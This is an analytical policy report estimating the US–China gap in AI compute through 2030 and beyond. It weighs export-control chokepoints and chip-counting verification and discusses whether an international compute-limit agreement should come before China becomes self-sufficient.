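China generated a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) quotes Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, as saying that of AI's key inputs, "energy is the one where the U.S. is least competitive." *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026) also rates China ahead in energy, but rates the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

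At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger campus, the 25.5 million H100e of the fast case would draw about 53 gigawatts. That is about 5% of China's average generation in 2023, so China could power even these inefficient chips without much trouble. Its advantage in electricity would become important only if it had far more chips. Its compute could then keep growing past the point where a lack of power might stop American growth.

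The Chinese government has also put more than $150 billion into the chip industry since 2014, and in 2024 it added a fund of up to $47.5 billion, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The government can also approve projects quickly and override local opposition. Its money lets factories keep running at yields that would bankrupt a private company, which matters for memory chips, but it has not yet given China a working EUV machine.

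Forecasts of the Chinese chip market fit the slow case better than the fast one. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese AI chip sales to reach $67 billion in 2030, with 86% from Chinese suppliers, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. Chinese suppliers would then sell $58 billion of chips, up from about $21 billion in 2026. If China makes about 1 million H100e in 2026, making 6 million in 2030 with those sales would require 2.2 times as much compute per dollar as in 2026. Making 15 million would require 5.5 times as much, which is a lot to expect in four years.

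Such forecasts can be too low, though. Tao cites a 2025 forecast by the market researcher IDC that China would have 2,782 EFLOPS of 16-bit compute by 2028. That is 2.8 million H100e, which China has probably passed already.

Better software would help China get more from its chips, perhaps a third more from the 910C. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers present, and it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's software could improve as more Chinese developers use its chips and find the faults, since Nvidia's software improved in much the same way.

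Huawei also links far more chips into one machine than Nvidia does. It plans a system of 15,488 chips for late 2027, while the largest system Nvidia plans for 2028 has 576. Linking more chips can make up for weak individual chips when a model is spread across many of them. But data between distant chips in Huawei's system passes through shared connections, and Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how much this slows the system. Linking chips also doesn't increase a country's total compute.

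### After 2030

Some forecasters give China a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, because by then China may have working EUV machines and the United States may be short of electricity. Both are plausible. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* identifies chip manufacturing and weak software as the main obstacles, and China could eventually overcome both.

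If Chinese output doubled every year from the fast case's 15 million H100e in 2030, while the United States kept adding 72 million a year, China would pass the United States in yearly additions in 2033 and in total stock in 2035. Both dates would be about a year later if China started from the slow case, or if American additions grew by 25% a year.

With five more doublings, China would be making 480 million H100e in 2035, almost five times what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. Stacked logic dies would provide only part of that growth. Huawei's roadmap for stacked phone chips has transistor density rising 37% between 2030 and 2031. Most of the rest would have to come from many more wafers or from EUV machines. China could therefore overtake the US in the mid-2030s, but only if its chipmaking does far better than most current forecasts predict.

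China could be close to self-sufficient in AI chips long before it reaches parity with the United States. Both cases in the worked table assume that China imports no AI chips after 2026, and it still trails by 11 to 1 or 20 to 1 in 2030. It might also still need foreign lithography machines to make its chips, in which case it would not be self-sufficient.

### A range for 2030

If the United States keeps enforcing its controls about as strictly as it does now, its lead in 2030 will probably be between 5 to 1 and 20 to 1. A ratio near 10 to 1, close to today's, seems most likely. The lead would reach the high end only if Chinese growth is slow and there is almost no smuggling or renting, and it would fall to the low end only if China grows fast, the American buildout slows and some smuggling continues. If the United States allows large-scale renting through American cloud companies, Rhodium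 Group's range of between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1 is a better estimate.

As a partial check, Europe 2031 projects that China will have about 15% of the world's AI compute in 2031 and the United States a little under 70%, a ratio of 4.6 to 1. But it measures compute by electricity use, which overstates China's share because Chinese chips are less efficient. By its own figures, China has 11.5% of the world total today measured by power, but only about 5% measured in H100e. Applying the same correction to China's 2031 share would widen the American lead to about 11 to 1.

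The lead would be smaller in memory bandwidth, so for inference China could be considerably closer than the H100e ratio suggests.

The range depends most on how much compute China makes in 2030. In the fast case, 59% of China's stock at the end of 2030 is less than a year old. If shortages of working memory or lithography machines kept output at the 2029 level of 5 million H100e, the American lead would be 18 to 1 instead of 11 to 1.

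## How much leverage do Western chokepoints give, and when would it end?

Western chokepoints will probably keep slowing the growth of China's AI compute into the early 2030s. They are much less useful for enforcing a fixed limit on training, because China already has enough chips to exceed the limits considered below. They have also not led to an agreement. Beijing has held back from buying the American chips it was allowed to buy, and it has leverage of its own in rare earths. Limits on compute are not on the published agenda of any official talks.

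### Self-sufficiency, breakout and parity

The end of Western leverage could mean any of three dates. The first is self-sufficiency, after which withholding foreign supplies would no longer slow China's chip production. The second is parity with the United States. The third is breakout, a term from nuclear arms control, when China's own output is large enough to break a particular limit.

A country can break out of an agreement without being self-sufficient in chipmaking, because a factory full of Dutch machines can make the chips for a forbidden training run for as long as the machines keep working. It also doesn't need to match the other country's chip supply, because the number of chips needed to exceed a fixed limit doesn't depend on how many the other country has.

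| Milestone | Probable date |
|---|---|
| Breakout from a limit of 10^24 operations per training run | Already passed |
| Breakout from a limit of 5×10^26 operations per training run | Between 2026 and 2028 |
| Self-sufficiency, including chipmaking tools | Early to mid-2030s |
| Parity | Mid-2030s at the earliest |

The breakout date would be different under a limit on total holdings. If each country could hold at most 10 million H100e, China would reach the limit in late 2029 in the fast case of the earlier projection to 2030, and during 2030 in the slow case.

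### How long each chokepoint may last

A chokepoint gives the West leverage only while China wants the product and cannot get it elsewhere. The leverage also depends on how soon a cutoff would hurt China.

| Chokepoint | Effect of a cutoff | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | China's stock grows more slowly, but chips already there keep working | Past 2030, with declining value |
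| Cloud access | Chinese users lose the compute at once | Past 2030 |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Production falls once stockpiles run out | Until about 2029 or 2030 |
| Chipmaking tools | Factories cannot expand as fast | Into the early or mid-2030s |
| Parts and servicing for tools | Existing factories gradually lose output | About as long as the tools |

**Finished chips.** Huawei will probably remain about four years behind Nvidia through 2030, so Chinese developers will still want American chips. But those chips will matter less as China makes more of its own. If the United States sold China 4 million H100e a year, about 4% of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028, it would nearly quadruple the compute China added that year. In 2030, the same sales would equal two thirds of China's own production in the slow case and about a quarter in the fast case.

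Cloud access to chips gives the most immediate leverage, because the chips never enter China and the operator can cut off a customer in a day. The United States began using this leverage in November 2026, when it restricted remote access. Because it has already carried out much of its threat to cut off access, it can now mainly offer to restore it. That offer could still be very valuable in 2030, when renting adds about as much to China's compute in Rhodium Group's scenarios as fast growth in its own chipmaking does. It would be less valuable if Huawei could supply data centers in third countries, which is one reason the United States has tried to keep Huawei out of them.

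High-bandwidth memory (HBM) will probably limit Huawei's production through 2028, but in Epoch AI's optimistic case, logic dies are about as scarce as memory by 2030. The chokepoint could last longer if the memory maker CXMT cannot raise its yields. But the last cutoff was slow to hurt Huawei, because the company was still using stockpiled Samsung memory almost two years later.

Lithography will probably be the last chokepoint China overcomes. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that Huawei was aiming for 5 nm production with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light by 2026 and volume production in 2027. By late 2026, China's EUV prototype had still made no chips. China still makes only about five of the older immersion lithography machines a year. The AI Futures Project expected commercial-scale EUV production in the mid-2030s, but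 forecasts about Chinese chipmaking have often underestimated its progress, so the early 2030s is also plausible.

**Parts and servicing** are the only chokepoint that could reduce what China's existing factories make. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, from July 2025, noted that ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron could still service machines that SMIC uses for advanced chips. US officials had drafted a measure to force the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on this servicing. The United States could not use this chokepoint fully without the two countries' cooperation, because the engineers and most of the parts come from them.

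Beijing is trying to reduce this dependence. It has told Chinese chip factories to buy half their tools from Chinese suppliers, according to *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026). A factory could meet that target with etching and deposition tools, in which Chinese companies are strong, and still depend on ASML for lithography.

### How many chips would break a limit?

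The number of chips needed for a training run depends on its size, its length and how efficiently it uses the chips:

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds)

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% of that speed is a reasonable assumption for a large training run. A 100-day run (8.64 million seconds) of 5×10^26 operations would therefore need about 145,000 H100e (5×10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64×10^6)), and a 100-day run of 10^24 would need about 290.

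The table compares these requirements with the Chinese output used in the earlier projection. The 2026 figure covers Huawei chips with Chinese memory.

| Year | Chinese output, H100e | Share needed for 5×10^26 | Share needed for 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 500,000 | 29% | 0.06% |
| 2027 | 1 million | 15% | 0.03% |
| 2028 | 1.5 million | 10% | 0.02% |
| 2030, slow case | 6 million | 2.4% | 0.005% |
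| 2030, fast case | 15 million | 1% | 0.002% |

With Chinese HBM, Huawei will probably make about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. Even then, China could exceed the higher limit with a tenth of its output.

The result for 2026 is uncertain because most of the 500,000 H100e comes from the Ascend 950PR, which has slow memory and is poorly suited to training. Chips with Chinese HBM were expected to provide only 120,000 H100e, too few for a 100-day run, and Chinese HBM production has started late. On Epoch AI's figures, there would be enough of these chips for such a run in 2027, or in 2028 if the delays continue.

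China would not have to wait for new production, though, because it already has about 3 million H100e inside its borders, some 20 times what the larger run needs. Huawei's Horinger campus, with an estimated 81,000 H100e, could do 5×10^26 operations in about six months if its chips worked as a single cluster at 40% of their rated speed. The run would take about eight months after allowing for the Ascend 910C's weaker performance in practice.

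A single Huawei CloudMatrix system, which has 384 chips and is equivalent to about 307 H100s, could complete the smaller run of 10^24 operations in about 94 days. Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 systems built from the same type of chip.

Several assumptions could change these numbers by about a factor of two. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would halve the number of chips needed if the run were equally efficient. Huawei's weak software could increase it, though that problem may be shrinking. Bresnick notes that Zhipu AI, a Chinese startup, has released a model trained on Chinese chips. A government could also use fewer chips by accepting a slower run, since about 40,000 H100e would be enough for 5×10^26 operations in a year.

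The lower limit would be much harder to enforce. At Horinger's efficiency, the 145,000 H100e for the larger run would draw about 300 megawatts, enough to need large cooling equipment that satellites can see. Inspectors could perhaps find such a run from outside. The 290 H100e for the smaller run would draw about 0.6 megawatts, which many ordinary buildings could supply. To enforce the lower limit, inspectors would need to know where small groups of chips were and what those chips were doing.

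### Concentrated compute

CSIS makes a similar argument about competition without limits. It considers national totals the wrong measure, because China needs only enough compute in one place for one developer to match the leading American developers. The paper compares this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country does not need as many weapons as its rival. It expected China to be able to match the 100,000-chip clusters then used for the largest American training runs, and possibly later clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 chips.

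The paper puts the American lead at the end of 2025 at about 3 to 1, but it counts chips and relies partly on projected deliveries. The lead in processing power was considerably larger. The paper's forecast about clusters also counts chips. Horinger has more than 100,000 chips, as CSIS expected, but only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. To match Colossus 2, China would have to bring together more than a third of the compute inside its borders. It could in principle, but its other developers and businesses would lose the use of those chips.

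CSIS expects that concentrating its chips will eventually stop working for China. If training a leading model takes millions of chips by 2030, a mix of smuggled, imported and domestic chips will not be enough. In that case, export controls are useful mainly because the number of chips needed keeps rising faster than China can supply them.

If a limit on training kept American developers at 5×10^26 operations, the compute China needed to overtake them would stay at about 145,000 H100e instead of rising, while Chinese output kept growing. The controls that might keep China behind in an open race would therefore do little to keep it from breaking the limit.

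China would still be taking a risk, because the United States has about ten times as much compute and could respond with a much larger run if it discovered the violation in time. CSIS thinks the United States may not learn of major Chinese advances until one or two years after they happen. The paper suggests that China could hide large clusters at aluminum smelters or near hydroelectric dams, where heavy electricity use would not stand out. A satellite that measures cooling equipment would be more likely to reveal them than monitoring power consumption alone.

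### Does dependence buy agreement?

The H200 is the clearest test of how much Beijing will give up for American chips. Beijing was slow to approve imports, and sales fell far short of Chinese companies' early orders. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November there had been "a paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent added that China was probably many years behind.

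The low sales reflect government policy more than a lack of demand. Bresnick reports that Beijing told data center operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and told AI developers to use Chinese chips for inference. Officials also considered allowing H200s for advanced research. Bresnick describes this as a portfolio, in which China builds up its own industry while its companies use foreign chips where they need them most.

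Beijing could also hold back because Chinese companies were still renting better chips abroad. Its behavior in the first ten months of 2026 therefore does not show that it would give up foreign compute altogether. Its response to losing remote access will be a better test.

China also has a chokepoint: rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. It added seven of them to its export control list in April 2025, and its restrictions on licenses for the metals and magnets threatened production lines around the world. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the US decided in July to allow H20 sales again in return for magnets. As Rhodium Group recounts, this contradicted Bessent, who had told the Senate there would be no such trade.

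In November 2025, China promised to effectively eliminate its current and proposed controls on rare earths, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). Trump announced the H200 policy a month later. In September 2026, Washington was still pressing Beijing over magnets, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

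Bresnick thinks fear of these controls pushed the Trump administration into a truce over technology. The timing fits, although Nvidia was also lobbying hard for the sales. The truce has not prevented all new restrictions. The US rule on remote access took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Rare earths seem to make it harder, but not impossible, for the United States to impose its own controls.

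In these exchanges, chips secured access to rare earths, if anything. No government appears to have offered chips in return for limits on AI, so the failure to get such limits is weak evidence about whether an offer would work.

Leverage also depends on which controls the United States would be willing to lift. Rhodium Group distinguishes foundational controls, meant to hold back China's chip industry, from transactional ones, which the United States can lift in a bargain. Controls on chipmaking tools are foundational. They will probably last longest and matter most to China, but lifting them would help China become self-sufficient sooner, which would end the leverage. Finished chips are easier to offer in a bargain, but China has already shown that it will limit how many it buys.

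*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, gives three reasons not to treat chips as a permanent chokepoint. Smugglers and brokers get around the controls. Better algorithms let developers do more with less hardware, as DeepSeek has shown. And countries benefit from AI by using it widely, and smaller models are often good enough for that.

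The argument about smuggling is correct but limited, because smuggled chips have not closed the gap. DeepSeek is a mixed example, because it relied on Nvidia chips and still needs them. American companies can also use better algorithms, and they have more compute to run them on. The third reason is more relevant to economic competition than to a limit meant to prevent the most dangerous training runs.

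Better algorithms would weaken a fixed limit, however. If developers needed half as much compute each year to reach the same ability, a model that now takes 145,000 H100e would take about 9,000 four years later. A limit of 5×10^26 operations would then allow far more capable models than it does today, so governments would have to keep lowering it. Each reduction would make it easier for China to break out.

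Chatham House wants the United States and its partners to combine controls with thresholds on training compute, restrictions on how people can use the most powerful models, and checks on who gets access through the cloud. China would be a target of these measures rather than a party to them, so they would not amount to a compute agreement.

China's suspicion of American motives is another obstacle. In talks in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then US national security advisor, said they naturally saw American proposals for limits as "a trap", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). This suspicion is reasonable, since the United States maintains export controls and says openly that it wants to stay ahead. Later that year the two sides agreed to keep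 AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but this required neither to give up any chips.

Beijing may also doubt that it is the weaker party. Asia Times reported that, before the September 2026 summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. That may be propaganda, but if Chinese leaders believe it, the compute gap will give the United States less leverage than it would if they thought China was behind.

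### Do controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Rhodium Group wrote in 2025 that the October 2022 controls had "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. Bresnick argues that stricter controls would now add little to that drive. Beijing identified advanced chips as a weakness more than a decade ago and has spent heavily on them since. It knows the United States could cut off supplies at any time, so a temporary relaxation would not change its plans.

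These claims are compatible because Rhodium Group is describing the effect of the first broad controls and Bresnick the effect of adding more. Neither claim supports the Trump administration's hope in 2025 that selling chips would keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, in Lutnick's word. Rhodium Group points out that selling China better American chips as Huawei improves would reward Chinese progress.

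The effect also depends on what the United States withholds. A ban on finished chips leads customers who would otherwise choose Nvidia to buy from Huawei. They bring in money and find faults in Huawei's software, which probably moves China somewhat closer to self-sufficiency. A ban on chipmaking tools makes it harder for Huawei's suppliers to expand, but also creates a market for Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC. ASML and Tokyo Electron have long argued that the controls help these rivals, though they have a commercial interest in saying so.

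Nobody has measured by how many years the controls have delayed or hastened China's self-sufficiency. China already seems so motivated to become self-sufficient that further controls would change its motivation little, but it is still short of working HBM and lithography machines. Tighter controls on tools and parts would therefore probably delay self-sufficiency. Tighter controls on finished chips would reduce China's compute in the meantime, but might bring self-sufficiency slightly forward.

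### What governments are discussing

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In September they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify.

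Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary of the dialogue did not list these subjects (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

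According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself. This goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it does not limit how much compute either country builds. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but tariffs are likely to take up much of that meeting because their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027.

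The United States has also been reluctant to agree to limits, and its leverage cannot produce a compute agreement while its government does not want one. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs. Trump said that new guardrails might endanger American leadership. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, insisted that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". It is easy for a country that is behind to call for safeguards, and Xi's support for them may not extend to inspections of Chinese data centers.

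Neither government is well organized to negotiate a compute agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or diplomacy on AI risks, and that China has a similar problem. Such an agreement would require more of both governments than the present dialogue does, because officials would have to count chips and inspect data centers as well as exchange information.

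Britain has proposed a broader agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to accept that humans must always retain control of AI. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue a "Manchester Compact". It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The announced elements don't include compute limits. Independent checks could make a later limit easier to verify, but Britain will first have to win over the United States, which has asked the G20 not to govern AI at all.

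## What is the case for an agreement before China is self-sufficient?

A few companies, most of them outside China, control the production of AI chips. While this lasts, governments can count new chips at the factory and punish violations of an agreement by withholding chips, tools or parts. Supporters of an early agreement therefore want one before China has its own supply chain. This is a strong reason to start counting chips soon, but a weaker one to rush into a limit on training, because China already has enough chips to exceed a low limit and will probably need foreign chipmaking tools into the early 2030s.

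Others think the United States should first use China's dependence to protect or widen its lead, so that it can slow down later without falling behind. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, is the best-known supporter of this view.

### The premises

The argument for an early agreement has four premises:

1. So few companies make AI chips and their main parts that inspectors could count almost every new chip.
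2. Nobody knows where all the existing chips are, and every year without counting adds to the number that inspectors could miss.
3. Suppliers outside China can enforce a limit by refusing to deliver chips, memory, tools and parts.
4. These advantages shrink as China builds a separate supply chain.

If all four are true, a limit on compute would be easier to check and enforce in 2027 than in 2035, but China might still refuse one.

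### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI staff (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a treaty that the United States and China would lead and that could last for decades. The table shows the treaty's limits on training. The last column assumes the chips run at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed.

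| Operations in a training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited | Almost 5 years or more |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring | 18 days to almost 5 years |
| Less than 10^22 | None | Up to 18 days |

The treaty would ban groups of chips larger than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. One group of this size would be of little use for a prohibited run, but 18 such groups could finish 10^24 operations in about 100 days if they could exchange data fast enough.

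The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would have prohibited it. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

Under the treaty, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would help find existing chips and bring them under monitoring. The coalition would track new chips from production onward and control exports of chips and the inputs for making them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight such proposals, reports that the treaty also includes caps on chip production. Any factory whose output inspectors could not track would have to stop production. Operators would have to switch off any chips if inspectors could not determine what they were doing.

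The rule on factories might be the most demanding part for China. SMIC, which makes Huawei's logic dies, and the memory maker CXMT would have to accept tracking or stop making parts for AI chips. In return, China might get easier access to foreign tools, since the export controls under such a treaty would be directed at countries that hadn't joined.

Scher and colleagues warn that supply-chain bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer governments wait. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

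### Counting chips at the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI study, examines how the two countries could check each other's compliance. It recommends focusing on chips rather than on finding secret data centers, because hidden data centers can be hard to detect and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. The chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

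Inspectors would first establish where each chip is, either by checking its owner's declaration or by recording the chip as it leaves the factory. They would then use cameras to check that it stays there. A chip could also report its own approximate location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers in known places. This would greatly reduce the need for inspectors to visit, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

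Scher and Thiergart also think export controls help, because concentrating AI compute in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that have to cooperate.

However, China's own supply chain is also narrow, because SMIC makes nearly all its advanced logic dies and CXMT and XMC make its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Inspectors could count chips there even if every tool in the factories were Chinese, as long as Beijing let them in.

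Self-sufficiency would mainly prevent outsiders from using foreign suppliers' records to check China's chip production. ASML knows how many lithography machines it has sold to China, which helps set an upper limit on what SMIC can produce. Samsung's memory shipments have helped analysts estimate Huawei's output. Foreign companies would have no such records for machines and memory made in China. The first premise therefore depends much less on foreign suppliers' records if China accepts inspections.

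The counting would also have to be very accurate to enforce a low limit. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 to show what Huawei would need to make enough Ascend 950s for a 100-day run.

| Size of run | H100e needed | Logic wafers | HBM wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^26 operations | 145,000 | 11,400 | 91,000 |
| 10^24 operations | 290 | 23 | 180 |

The larger run would take less than 2% of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity for the year, so inspectors who watched only SMIC might miss it. But it would take more HBM wafers than Huawei is expected to get from Chinese suppliers for its 2026 chips, and inspectors at CXMT would probably notice that. They could easily miss the few wafers needed for the smaller run.

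### Chips nobody has counted

Factory counting does not cover chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to show that the public record of these chips is incomplete. Of the 20.2 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to particular companies. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Even when the owner is known, the location may not be. Epoch AI had identified data centers containing only 15% of the total, though it was looking just for large ones.

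Governments could find many more chips, because they can require declarations and use customs and electricity records. Smuggled chips would be harder to find, since their owners have reason to avoid records. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, but might miss smaller ones. Smugglers had probably brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, enough to fill 29 to 160 sites of that size.

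The longer an agreement is delayed, the more AI compute China will acquire before factory counting begins. The table shows how much of China's 2030 stock would predate counting in the slow and fast cases of the earlier projection.

| Factory counting starts at the end of | Older chips' share in 2030, slow case | Older chips' share in 2030, fast case |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 21% | 12% |
| 2027 | 28% | 16% |
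| 2028 | 38% | 22% |
| 2029 | 59% | 41% |

China's stock of AI compute is growing so fast that an agreement starting as late as the end of 2028 would still cover most of the compute China has in 2030. If the agreement also capped production, there would be fewer new chips, so chips that predate the agreement would make up a larger share of the total.

Inspectors would find some of the older chips. If they missed a tenth, a count starting at the end of 2026 would leave China with about 300,000 H100e outside the system, and one starting at the end of 2029 would leave it with 850,000 to just over 1 million.

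But even 300,000 uncounted chips is twice what a 100-day run of 5×10^26 operations needs and about a thousand times what a run of 10^24 needs. An early start would mean fewer uncounted chips, but it would not make a low limit safe. The hidden chips would also become obsolete more slowly than in an open race. If the limit stayed the same, they could be used to break it for as long as they worked.

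### Enforcement by outside suppliers

Withholding supplies could help enforce a cap on total compute, such as 10 million H100e, by slowing China's growth toward it, but it can't stop a prohibited training run on chips that China already has. MIRI's treaty limits the size of training runs, so it would have to rely mainly on inspections.

Suppliers can punish a violation only by cutting off something they still supply. The United States has already restricted sales of its best chips and remote access to them. Further controls on chipmaking tools and servicing would depend largely on the Netherlands and Japan. To make a cutoff a stronger penalty, an agreement would probably have to restore some supplies first. China would then have more to lose by cheating, but it would also have more compute.

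China's dependence might also help to get an agreement in the first place. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. If that means withholding chips or tools, the threat will weaken as China develops substitutes. China's limited purchases of the H200 suggest that threats to withhold finished chips may already be weak.

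### Fewer developers to bind

The window for an agreement could also close for reasons unrelated to chip supply. *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a 2026 essay on the University of California San Diego blog China Focus, argues that growing commercial ties will make rules for AI harder to enforce. Its author, Charlie Andrade, is an undergraduate at the University of Kansas and was a runner-up in the blog's essay contest.

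Andrade argues that tariffs and export controls failed to pull American companies out of China because their business ties there were already too strong. Andrade thinks AI is still different because only about two dozen organizations in the two countries work at the frontier, and most have close links to the state. A rule might bind them now but not in five years, because Chinese developers are already selling access to their models abroad and powerful models that anyone can download are spreading.

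The essay is mostly about safety rules rather than compute limits. It recommends a channel for reporting incidents, shared tests for dangerous abilities and a few red lines, such as a ban on AI that carries out cyberattacks by itself. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel in September 2026.

This window may close sooner than the one for chip supply. Foreign providers already offer DeepSeek's latest model, while Chinese self-sufficiency in chips is probably years away. But a limit on the largest training runs would still mainly constrain the few developers with enough compute for them.

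Andrade also uses a test of economic pressure from William Norris, an expert on economic security at Texas A&M University. Pressure works if the target needs the product more than the country applying the pressure needs the trade, can't easily buy the product elsewhere, and finds the demand tolerable. The argument for an early agreement is strong on the second condition, because China still can't easily replace foreign HBM and lithography machines. It is weaker on the first, because the United States depends on Chinese rare earths. China might also find the demand intolerable if it saw a compute limit as permanent inferiority.

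### Extending the lead first

In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. An extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could, in Amodei's view, greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

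- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

Amodei says a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the American lead. His essay also urged the US government to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking tools from China, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

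Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) summarized the third step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". But neither description of this step mentions a mutual limit on compute, and the one-sided controls would continue.

Anthropic's May paper, *2028* (2026), argues that the United States should secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in AI capabilities. It recommends tighter controls on chips, tools and foreign data centers, and action against distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a better one. The paper supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts, which it predicts will be most productive when the United States is far ahead, but it does not call for an agreement to limit compute.

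Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking tools among its members and deny them to adversaries. Amodei hopes the whole world might eventually join, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so China's present government is unlikely to qualify.

Anthropic argues that a US lead would help with safety because, in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. It also argues that a large lead would give the United States more leverage over Beijing on AI governance.

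The United States may already be far enough ahead to adopt ordinary safety rules without losing its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American lead in compute and estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. A slowdown of a year or two would have a much larger effect, because it could erase the whole American lead of 12 to 24 months if China kept its own pace.

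Without such a lead, Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Chinese developers might slow down too, since they would have fewer new American models to learn from. But a lead can allow a long slowdown only once. After that, the United States would have to get China's cooperation or speed up again, so building a lead first mostly postpones the need for an agreement.

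The claim about leverage is largely untested. The United States has roughly ten times China's compute and has so far obtained a dialogue but no limits on compute. Its lead in capabilities has been much shorter than Anthropic wants, though, and a longer lead might get better results.

Scher and Thiergart accept part of the case for building a lead. They note that international cooperation might be unnecessary in the short term if strong export controls and security kept frontier development in the United States, where the government could regulate it directly. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that governance of such large risks cannot be limited to one group of democracies. It calls for the UN General Assembly to start work on verification before the next major leap in capability.

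Anthropic also has a commercial interest in limiting its Chinese competitors' compute, which is a reason to check its argument carefully but does not make the argument wrong. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai examines the business and political motives behind Anthropic's proposals.

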